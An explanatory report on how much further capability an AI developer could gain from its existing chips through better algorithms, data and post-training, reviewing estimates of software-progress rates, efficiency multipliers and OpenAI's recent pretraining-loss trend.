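# How much more capability an AI developer could get from the chips it already has

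## What a fixed stock of chips leaves free to change

The developer of a large AI model can improve it by using more chips or by making better use of the chips it has. Researchers call the second approach software progress, or algorithmic progress, and it includes everything from the model's design to the choice of text it learns from. Developers have nearly always done both at once, so it is hard to tell how much better their models could still become if their supply of new chips stopped today.

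How much more capability a developer could get from the chips it already has affects whether withholding new chips would stop a leading AI project or only slow it. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked nearly the same question with export controls in mind, and concluded that hardware limits would not prevent every gain from better algorithms. That conclusion is compatible with almost any amount of further progress, and their experiments used very small models.

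### Training, inference and experiments

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A developer's compute stock is the chips it already controls, measured by the total FLOP/s they can perform.

A developer divides its chips among three main uses: training, inference and experiments. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, and training compute is the total FLOP used to produce one model. Inference means running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Experiments are trial runs that test whether an idea works before researchers risk a full training run on it.

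Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. Post-training then turns the predictor into a useful assistant, mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

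Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The loss on a whole text is the average over all its tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.1 contributes 2.30, so a text of just those two tokens would have a loss of 1.50. The loss never reaches zero on ordinary text, because no predictor could know every next word in advance.

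Loss is so useful because it follows a scaling law. It falls predictably as training compute rises, provided that the developer splits the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Each tenfold increase in compute (an order of magnitude) removes roughly the same fraction of the loss that is still removable, so each one brings a smaller drop than the one before. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss does not measure what RL adds afterwards.

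### One hundred thousand chips for a hundred days

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Suppose that a training run achieves 40% of that speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and that the run lasts 100 days. These are round-number assumptions, and the arithmetic is short:

- 100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
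- 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds
- 4 × 10¹⁹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run takes 240 million chip-hours. Sanderson and colleagues cite 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, and 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released earlier that year. Ignoring differences between the chips, the example stock could repeat the first of these runs in 28 hours and the second in about 13 days. More recent models are closer in scale to the 240-million-chip-hour run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that the figure covers RL as well as pretraining. At 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the example stock would take 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

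The DeepSeek and Llama figures also give a first indication of how much software can do. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the Llama model, or better, on one-eleventh of the budget. Sanderson and colleagues warn against attributing the whole elevenfold difference to better algorithms, because the chips differed, the training data probably did too, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

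With no new chips, the developer could still raise training compute by running for longer, but this soon becomes impractical. Ten times the compute would turn the hundred-day run into one of nearly three years, and its methods would be that old by the end. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argues that in ordinary practice too, the faster algorithms improve, the more a developer loses by committing to a long run, because the run can't use ideas that arrive after it starts.

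Better software avoids the wait. If the developer finds a method that reaches the same loss with half the training compute, it can finish the same model in 50 days instead of 100. Or it can train for the full 100 days and get a model that would have taken about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method. Researchers therefore call this a gain in "effective compute", even though the chips have not changed.

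### The kinds of software gain

Better training algorithms change the model's design, or the procedure that sets its parameters, so that a given result takes fewer FLOP. The best-known example is the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Sanderson and colleagues compare published figures for machine translation, in which a leading earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and a basic transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less. Few advances reduce compute by nearly as much. When the same researchers combined several techniques that help models of every size and tested them in nanoGPT, a compact program for training small language models, the techniques together reduced the FLOP needed by at most a factor of 3.5.

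Better data can matter just as much. Developers filter web text, adjust the proportions of code, prose and mathematics, and generate new text with models they already have. Epoch AI, a research organisation, suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. One of its examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capability for about 3% of its training compute. On the example stock, the larger model takes a hundred days to train and the small one takes another three, but the small model does not surpass the larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but does much less to raise the highest level a developer can reach.

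A developer can also buy data or pay people to build practice tasks for RL by hand. Redwood Research is reluctant to count this as algorithmic progress, because it takes continued spending and does not reduce to a few ideas that fit in a small amount of code. The label hardly matters for a developer cut off from new chips, because it can still spend its hardware money on data.

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can also change its post-training. In Raschka's rough account, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools and files, lets the model apply it. Post-training can produce large gains while pretraining loss stays the same. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.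 *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a wider gap between two OpenAI models, with 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 at roughly equal loss, and credits RL with much of the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

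But RL also uses compute. Redwood Research cites OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor, o1. Some of the improvement from o1 to o3 therefore came from extra compute, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert from other uses.

Gains in inference efficiency reduce the FLOP that a finished model needs for each answer. They don't make the model more capable, but they free up chips. They also speed up RL, since most RL on language models begins with the model generating many attempts. If copies of a model come to do the work of human AI researchers, halving the compute needed for inference would double the number of copies that the same chips can run. Epoch AI distinguishes these gains from gains in training efficiency, and the two can improve at different rates.

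The last kind, fuller use of the chips, has the clearest limit. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would lift the example run from 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Perfect utilisation, which nobody achieves, would multiply the original figure by only 2.5. Storing numbers in a less precise format can add somewhat more. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov puts the usual benefit of switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at a factor of two on older chips. Any claim that software could multiply a developer's results by thousands or millions must therefore depend mainly on algorithms and data.

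### More chips per answer

Developers commonly let a model work for longer on each question, which usually improves the answers. This method is not on any of these lists, since the improvement comes only from using more computation for each answer.

Suppose that an answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP and that the developer gives its whole stock to inference, still at 40% utilisation. The chips then produce 40,000 answers a second. Improved inference code that halves the chip time per answer would raise this to 80,000 answers a second of the same quality. If the developer instead runs the model ten times as long on each question, output falls to 4,000 answers a second. That may be an excellent trade for a hard problem in mathematics, but the developer can make it only so many times before too few answers are left.

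Past gains from better training are hard to separate from gains from using more chips per answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that heavier RL, larger inference budgets and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, when capabilities also began to rise faster. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 thus reflects both better training and more chips per answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration in one measure, an index from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model five submissions and no outside tools. It suggests that this is because developers had not aimed their recent RL at tasks of this sort, so the result does not establish that the speed-up elsewhere came from using more chips per answer.

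A fair test would compare the models' performance at the same FLOP per answer. Even this is not perfect, because models learn to use a long working time well through training. An older model given the same FLOP would probably waste much of it.

### Rate, distance and cost

How far the example developer could get depends first on how fast software has been improving. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Progress may have sped up since that estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But developers were adding chips throughout these years, and some methods work better in larger runs. For this reason, *Do scale-dependent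 algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a forecast for fixed hardware needs a rate measured with training compute held constant, which is lower.

How much a developer can gain from a fixed stock of chips also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software alone, without better or more chips, could add about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. If that is right, the hundred-day run could one day match what would take 3.5 × 10³⁸ FLOP with today's methods. Reaching that point would take 12 years if software improved at a steady tenfold a year, 40 years at twofold, and 7 years at fiftyfold.

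The main reason to doubt that the rate would hold steady is that the research itself uses chips. Suppose the developer sets aside as much compute for experiments as one 100-day training run uses. It can try a thousand ideas if a test at a thousandth of full scale is enough to judge each one, but only ten if each test has to be a tenth of full scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, which draws on the work of Sanderson and colleagues, reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

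Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that a fixed stock limits how many experiments can run at once, and that each new model may take months to train. It regards neither obstacle as decisive, partly because better algorithms have meant that experiments and training runs need less compute. Forecasters' equations differ on this point. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so a million extra automated researchers would add nothing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds experiment compute fixed but counts researchers' labour as a second input, which grows with every improvement in the software.

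## Effective compute and how fast software has raised it

Researchers measure software progress by how much compute it saves. If a new training method reaches the same capability as an old one with half the training compute, its efficiency multiplier is 2. On a graph of capability against training compute, the better method's curve lies further to the left, and the multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two curves, expressed as a ratio.

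### The formula

Pretraining loss allows an exact version. Suppose that the loss of the old method follows the scaling law

L = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no predictor could remove. A and a are constants that researchers find by fitting the curve to a series of training runs. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss, and a determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

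Now run both methods with the same compute. The old method reaches a loss of L_old, and the new one reaches a lower loss, L_new. Multiplying the old method's compute by m would multiply its reducible loss by m^(−a). The two methods therefore match when

(L_old − E) × m^(−a) = L_new − E

and solving for m gives

m = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/a)

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used fit, known as the Chinchilla fit after a model from the same work. It has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of text, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. If the developer always splits its compute optimally between the two, the exponents combine into a single one of (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. That makes 1/a about 6.7, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. A method that cuts reducible loss by 10%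 has a multiplier of (1/0.9)^6.7, or about 2, and one that halves it has a multiplier of about 100.

The amount of compute that a given fall in loss is equivalent to depends on E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data. Nobody observes E directly. In the Chinchilla fit, it is 1.69 for the text used there. If that is right, a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.97 is equivalent to doubling compute. If E were 1.50, the same fall would be equivalent to only 1.5 times as much compute.

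Effective compute is training compute times the efficiency multiplier, so it is always measured relative to a particular older method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the methods of 2012 as its baseline and estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments had grown 7.5 million times by 2018. It attributed a factor of 300,000 to larger training runs and a factor of 25 to better algorithms, so effective compute would have grown only 25 times if training compute had stayed constant.

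Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people also take. It guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's performance by about one standard deviation of human ability, roughly the step from the middle of a profession to its top sixth.

The formula also assumes that both methods have the same E and a. If the new method has a larger a, its multiplier grows with the size of the training run, so a single number can't describe it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer's multiplier grows in this way.

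### Cases that strain the definition

DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, used about 3% as much training compute as the larger model. The multiplier is 33 if only the small model's training run is counted, but slightly below 1 if the larger model's run, which the small model depended on, is counted too. Synthetic data raises the same problem, because the compute used by the model that wrote the text is not included in the new model's total. A multiplier that leaves out the earlier model's compute is therefore useful only to a developer that wants a cheaper version of a model it already has.

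Developers also train small models on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because smaller models cost less to run. The Chinchilla work put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters now trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter, counting only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. On the Chinchilla fit, moving from 20 to 1,040 tokens per parameter at constant loss yields a model a quarter of the size for about three times the training compute. Even though the training method is the same, this looks like fourfold progress when measured by model size and a threefold decline when measured by training compute.

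The multiplier is undefined if the old method's loss levels off above L_new, because no amount of compute will close the gap. Hernandez and Brown discuss a milder case from the board game Go. Scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. For brute-force search, the factor would be astronomical. They recommend studying the whole curve in such cases. They also argue that most measurements understate progress because they begin when a capability first appears, which leaves out the advances that made it possible.

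Loss does not reflect much of what developers now work on. In May 2025 Redwood Research guessed that algorithms were improving about 4.5-fold a year on tasks such as software engineering, and somewhat less than threefold when measured by loss alone. Researchers can measure the same horizontal shift with a benchmark score instead of loss, but the multiplier then depends on the benchmark. Redwood Research notes that recent gains in competition programming were far larger than those in most other domains. A higher score may also reflect more compute per answer.

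### Two ways to estimate the yearly rate

Most estimates come from models that developers have already released. One approach tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a fixed score. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. They retrained later designs from public code, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet, and counted the FLOP. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

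Even this careful study depends on seemingly minor choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The choice of target score matters far more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found a halving time of 7.7 months for models that label 60% of images correctly and 0.67 months for those that label 88% correctly, which is about 250,000-fold a year. Few models reach the highest scores, so a trend line fitted to them can have almost any slope. Epoch AI gives a similar example from language models. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute, which implies a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

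The other approach fits one equation to many models at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected the loss, size, training data and publication date of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla equation and assumed that the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens each grow by a constant factor every year. Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, roughly 2 to 6, and attributes it to a 2024 study.

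Pooling many models reduces the noise, but the accuracy of the result depends on the assumed equation. Model size and date also rose together throughout the period, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them lowered the loss. The estimated trend implies a 22,000-fold gain when extended over 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

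Parker Whitfill, a co-author of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, has raised a more damaging objection. An equation in which software quality depends only on the date implies that all labs are equally efficient at any given time. If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, the equation attributes their whole lead to compute, so it overstates the effect of compute and understates software progress. If the most efficient labs instead train small models, it understates the effect of compute and overstates software progress. Epoch AI reports Whitfill's calculation that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of one published estimate. A ninth of the 2024 rate would mean a halving time of about six years. Anson Ho, who wrote both the review for Epoch AI and the paper being criticized, concedes that the objection may be devastating.

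In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a common scale of capability. To avoid the overlap between compute and date, they estimated the value of extra compute within families of Llama models that share a recipe, where differences in software should not affect the result. Each unit of log compute added 0.168 points of capability. Among leading models, excluding distilled ones, capability rose by 0.297 points a year after adjusting for compute. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives an estimate that software multiplies effective compute by about 6 each year.

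The 0.168 is an average over three families of four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and put the full range at 1 to 50.

### The numbers side by side

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running several benchmarks on models available between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best performance for the money, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins caused some of that fall. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because competition among hosts should keep prices close to cost. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about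 threefold a year.

That figure is for inference, and it means that the number of answers of the same quality a developer can produce with a fixed stock of chips triples each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

| Source | What it holds constant | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | accuracy on images; counts training compute | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
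| Ho and colleagues (2024) | loss on text; counts training compute | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | score across 38 benchmarks; counts training compute | to late 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark score; counts inference cost | 2024–2025 | 3 |
| Redwood Research | performance on useful tasks; a judgement | two years to May 2025 | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI | capability, counting all training compute; a judgement | 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) |

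Across the studies of pretraining that Epoch AI reviewed, the error bars run from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its best guess of 10x is higher than most of the central estimates because it tries to include post-training, for which there is almost no public data on compute. As a check that needs no statistics, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released about five years later. Both models used the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap suggests a rate of 2x to 5x a year.

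Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools the price estimate with three from training, giving most weight to inference, and estimates a 2.5-fold increase a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. In Tadepalli's model of whether software progress could sustain itself on fixed hardware, this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Because the rate compounds, three years at 2.5 would multiply a developer's effective compute by 16, while three years at 10 would multiply it by 1,000.

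### How much of the progress is data

The faster estimates are hard to reconcile with the visible changes developers have made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had risen tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but Epoch AI points out that the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In Epoch AI's summary of the argument, developers used to train on raw web text but now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also pay heavily for it, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Millidge also cites Microsoft's small Phi models, which owe much of their strength to synthetic text.

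Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and tries to quantify it. Leaving aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and text, Byrnes estimates a two- or threefold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Five smaller changes together contribute less than 1.5-fold, and Byrnes allows another twofold for tricks unmeasured in the literature. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes attributes much of the remaining improvement to data, and thinks distillation explains most of the threefold yearly fall in inference costs, since small models improve whenever the large models that teach them do.

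Byrnes tests this account on nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training a small chatbot. For $73, it trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the code to the chips, and 8 from better data. The three software factors multiply to 100 over seven years, or 1.9 per year. But Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 to 10 after readers listed techniques that the first version had missed. A count of published techniques also omits any that companies keep secret.

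Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2025 that software was raising effective compute about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. Suppose that a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, that adding more chips lowers this to 40%, and that its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The engineers' fix is a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% should not count it again. If Byrnes is right, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would not get part of the fourfold gain, because it would have no such slowdown to fix.

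Epoch AI doubts that better data explain all of the progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. Better data also explain gains on benchmarks more easily than gains in loss. Byrnes expects that expert-written data mostly improve benchmark scores and practical use, so they can't account for much of the 2.7-fold yearly gain on the loss of ordinary text. Byrnes explains that estimate by the growing advantage of transformers in larger runs. The 2024 study can't determine how much of the gain came from data, because a model that needs less text to reach a given loss may have a better algorithm or may have been trained on better text.

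Capabilities kept rising over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data are the more likely reason. If data do account for most of the recent gains, that is on balance good news for a developer without new chips, because it can still spend money on data. But it can't distil from a model too large to train on its own chips unless someone else supplies one.

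### Magic's tenfold claim

A recent company report suggests that a small developer can still find very large gains. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 8, 2026) reports that the company, which builds coding models, has a pretraining recipe more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. Magic's largest run in the comparison used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would take the example stock of 100,000 chips about 11 hours.

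Magic trained models of several sizes, measured their loss on text held out of the training data, and fitted a scaling law. It then measured each rival model's loss on the same text and used the scaling law to estimate how much compute its own recipe would need to match that loss. It measured loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token, so that it could compare models that split text into tokens differently. Magic estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens.

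On private code, Magic's recipe needed 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro and 31 times less than Kimi K2. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, it needed 127 times less than DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 15 times less than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. To make the comparison fairer, Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its own training data. It could not do the same for its rivals' training data, so any remaining overlap would favour them. It also had another company, Fireworks, confirm the rivals' results.

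Part of the gap nevertheless reflects what the rivals were trying to build. DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on about 675 tokens for each parameter in use, presumably to make it cheap to run. On the Chinchilla fit, that choice alone multiplies the training compute needed by about 2.5, which would reduce the factor of 48 to about 19. The fit comes from dense models and may overstate the increase for a mixture-of-experts model like this one. Magic does not publish the sizes of its own models, so outsiders can't make the same adjustment for them.

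The multipliers also vary widely by subject. Magic's multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120 on computer science papers and 21 on mathematics papers. A better optimiser or architecture would probably help about equally with both, so the sixfold difference suggests that much of the advantage came from the choice of training text. Magic credits tens of changes to architecture, optimiser, training objective and data, but does not say how much each contributed.

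Magic reports that its efficiency rose 505-fold between late 2024 and September 2026. That figure doesn't measure how fast the field moves, because Magic started well behind. The company estimates that it needed a 24-fold improvement to match Nemotron 3, and that it then improved another 21-fold. This supports Whitfill's objection, since labs working at the same time evidently differ in efficiency by a factor of ten or more.

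Magic could not include Claude, Gemini or GPT because their developers do not release the base models. Its results therefore do not show whether the largest companies already have recipes as good as its own.

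## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's own loss records show

In November 2026, about two months after Magic's report, OpenAI published loss figures for its own models. Pachocki plotted the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of code from OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI kept this code out of the training data.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists losses for later models: 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means about 47%.

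Most of that improvement is very recent. Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and says the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki expects the loss to keep falling. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he predicts further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. His forecast deserves some weight because he can see research inside OpenAI that outsiders can't, but the plotted values don't show what caused the fall.

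### A break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to the released models, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The second line covers only nine months and a few models, so its slope is uncertain. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

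Under an ordinary scaling law, the curve should flatten over time. Suppose the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is 0.5, so a model with a loss of 0.90 has 0.40 left to remove, and effective compute grows tenfold every year. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss. The loss then falls by 0.12 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 in the third. For the curve to steepen instead, effective compute must grow much faster than before. With the same losses and exponent, the slope before the break corresponds to growth of about 1.5-fold a year, and the slope after it to about 27-fold.

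The estimate of 1.5-fold a year is oddly low, because it should include the effect of larger training runs as well as better software, yet it is below most published estimates for software alone. Changing the assumed irreducible loss does little to explain this, since any value from 0 to 0.7 gives between 1.2-fold and 2.2-fold a year. Either OpenAI's methods barely improved for three years, or the company used its improvements for something other than lower loss.

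The second explanation is more likely. The research firm SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. A method that produces an equally good model with less compute may have a large efficiency multiplier, but loss plotted against date stays flat. So some of the factor of seven comes from an unusually low starting rate.

### Could the measurement be at fault?

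The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz, who reports the concern, doubts this explanation but does not rule it out.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) offers some evidence against one version of the worry, which is that recent models could improve on a test made of code just because they train on more code, without getting better at predicting other text. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov's conclusions about capability hardly depended on which one he used.

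This makes Ord's concern less serious but doesn't settle it. Losses on individual datasets agreed less closely than losses on the mixtures, and OpenAI's test comes from a single codebase. If Ord is right, the graph would overstate how widely the gain from adding code to the training data applies, but it would still be a real software gain, and useful to a developer that wants its models to do AI research.

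OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the published values may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have an 11% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal about 0.81 on GPT-4's scale. So the change could have hidden a substantial improvement in 2024, and the early part of the curve may be steeper than it looks.

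It could not have produced the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The programmer Simon Willison reports an experiment by William Liu in which seven models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, gave the same token count. They probably share a tokenizer, so a second change is unlikely to explain the fall between those models. The experiment did not include GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 or GPT-6.2.

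OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out data, which makes every loss value less precise. But all the models predicted the same code, so an unusually difficult file would raise all their losses and largely cancel out of the comparison. An error would create a false trend only if it favoured the newer models.

Changes in the training recipe might do that. Kaplan, responding to OpenAI's post, pointed out several that can worsen a model's loss without harming its performance after RL. 凤凰网 reports that they include changes to how the developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each training update) near the end of pretraining, and to whether the test data's format matches the training data's. If OpenAI reversed such a change in early 2026, its loss would drop with little real improvement in the model. But the reversal would lower the loss only once, and OpenAI's loss has kept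 falling across several models.

### A backlog, or faster research

In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a simpler explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. According to gw, OpenAI tried and failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining, while researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. When OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply all those improvements at once and train on far more compute than before.

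The evidence is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's break. gw guesses from public information that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI's largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more further runs, each larger than the last.

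The published values are compatible with this account. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.149, or about 0.04 a year. If OpenAI made steady progress but could not use it until 2026, then 0.04 is the better estimate of its underlying pace, and the recent rate is less than four times as fast. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, the whole fall is equivalent to effective compute growing about 2.3-fold a year, which can be explained without a sudden change in research productivity. If the irreducible loss is 0.7, however, the same fall would imply growth of almost tenfold a year.

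It is also possible that research really has sped up. AI models now help write code and run experiments at the companies that build them. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Outsiders have little direct evidence for checking this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

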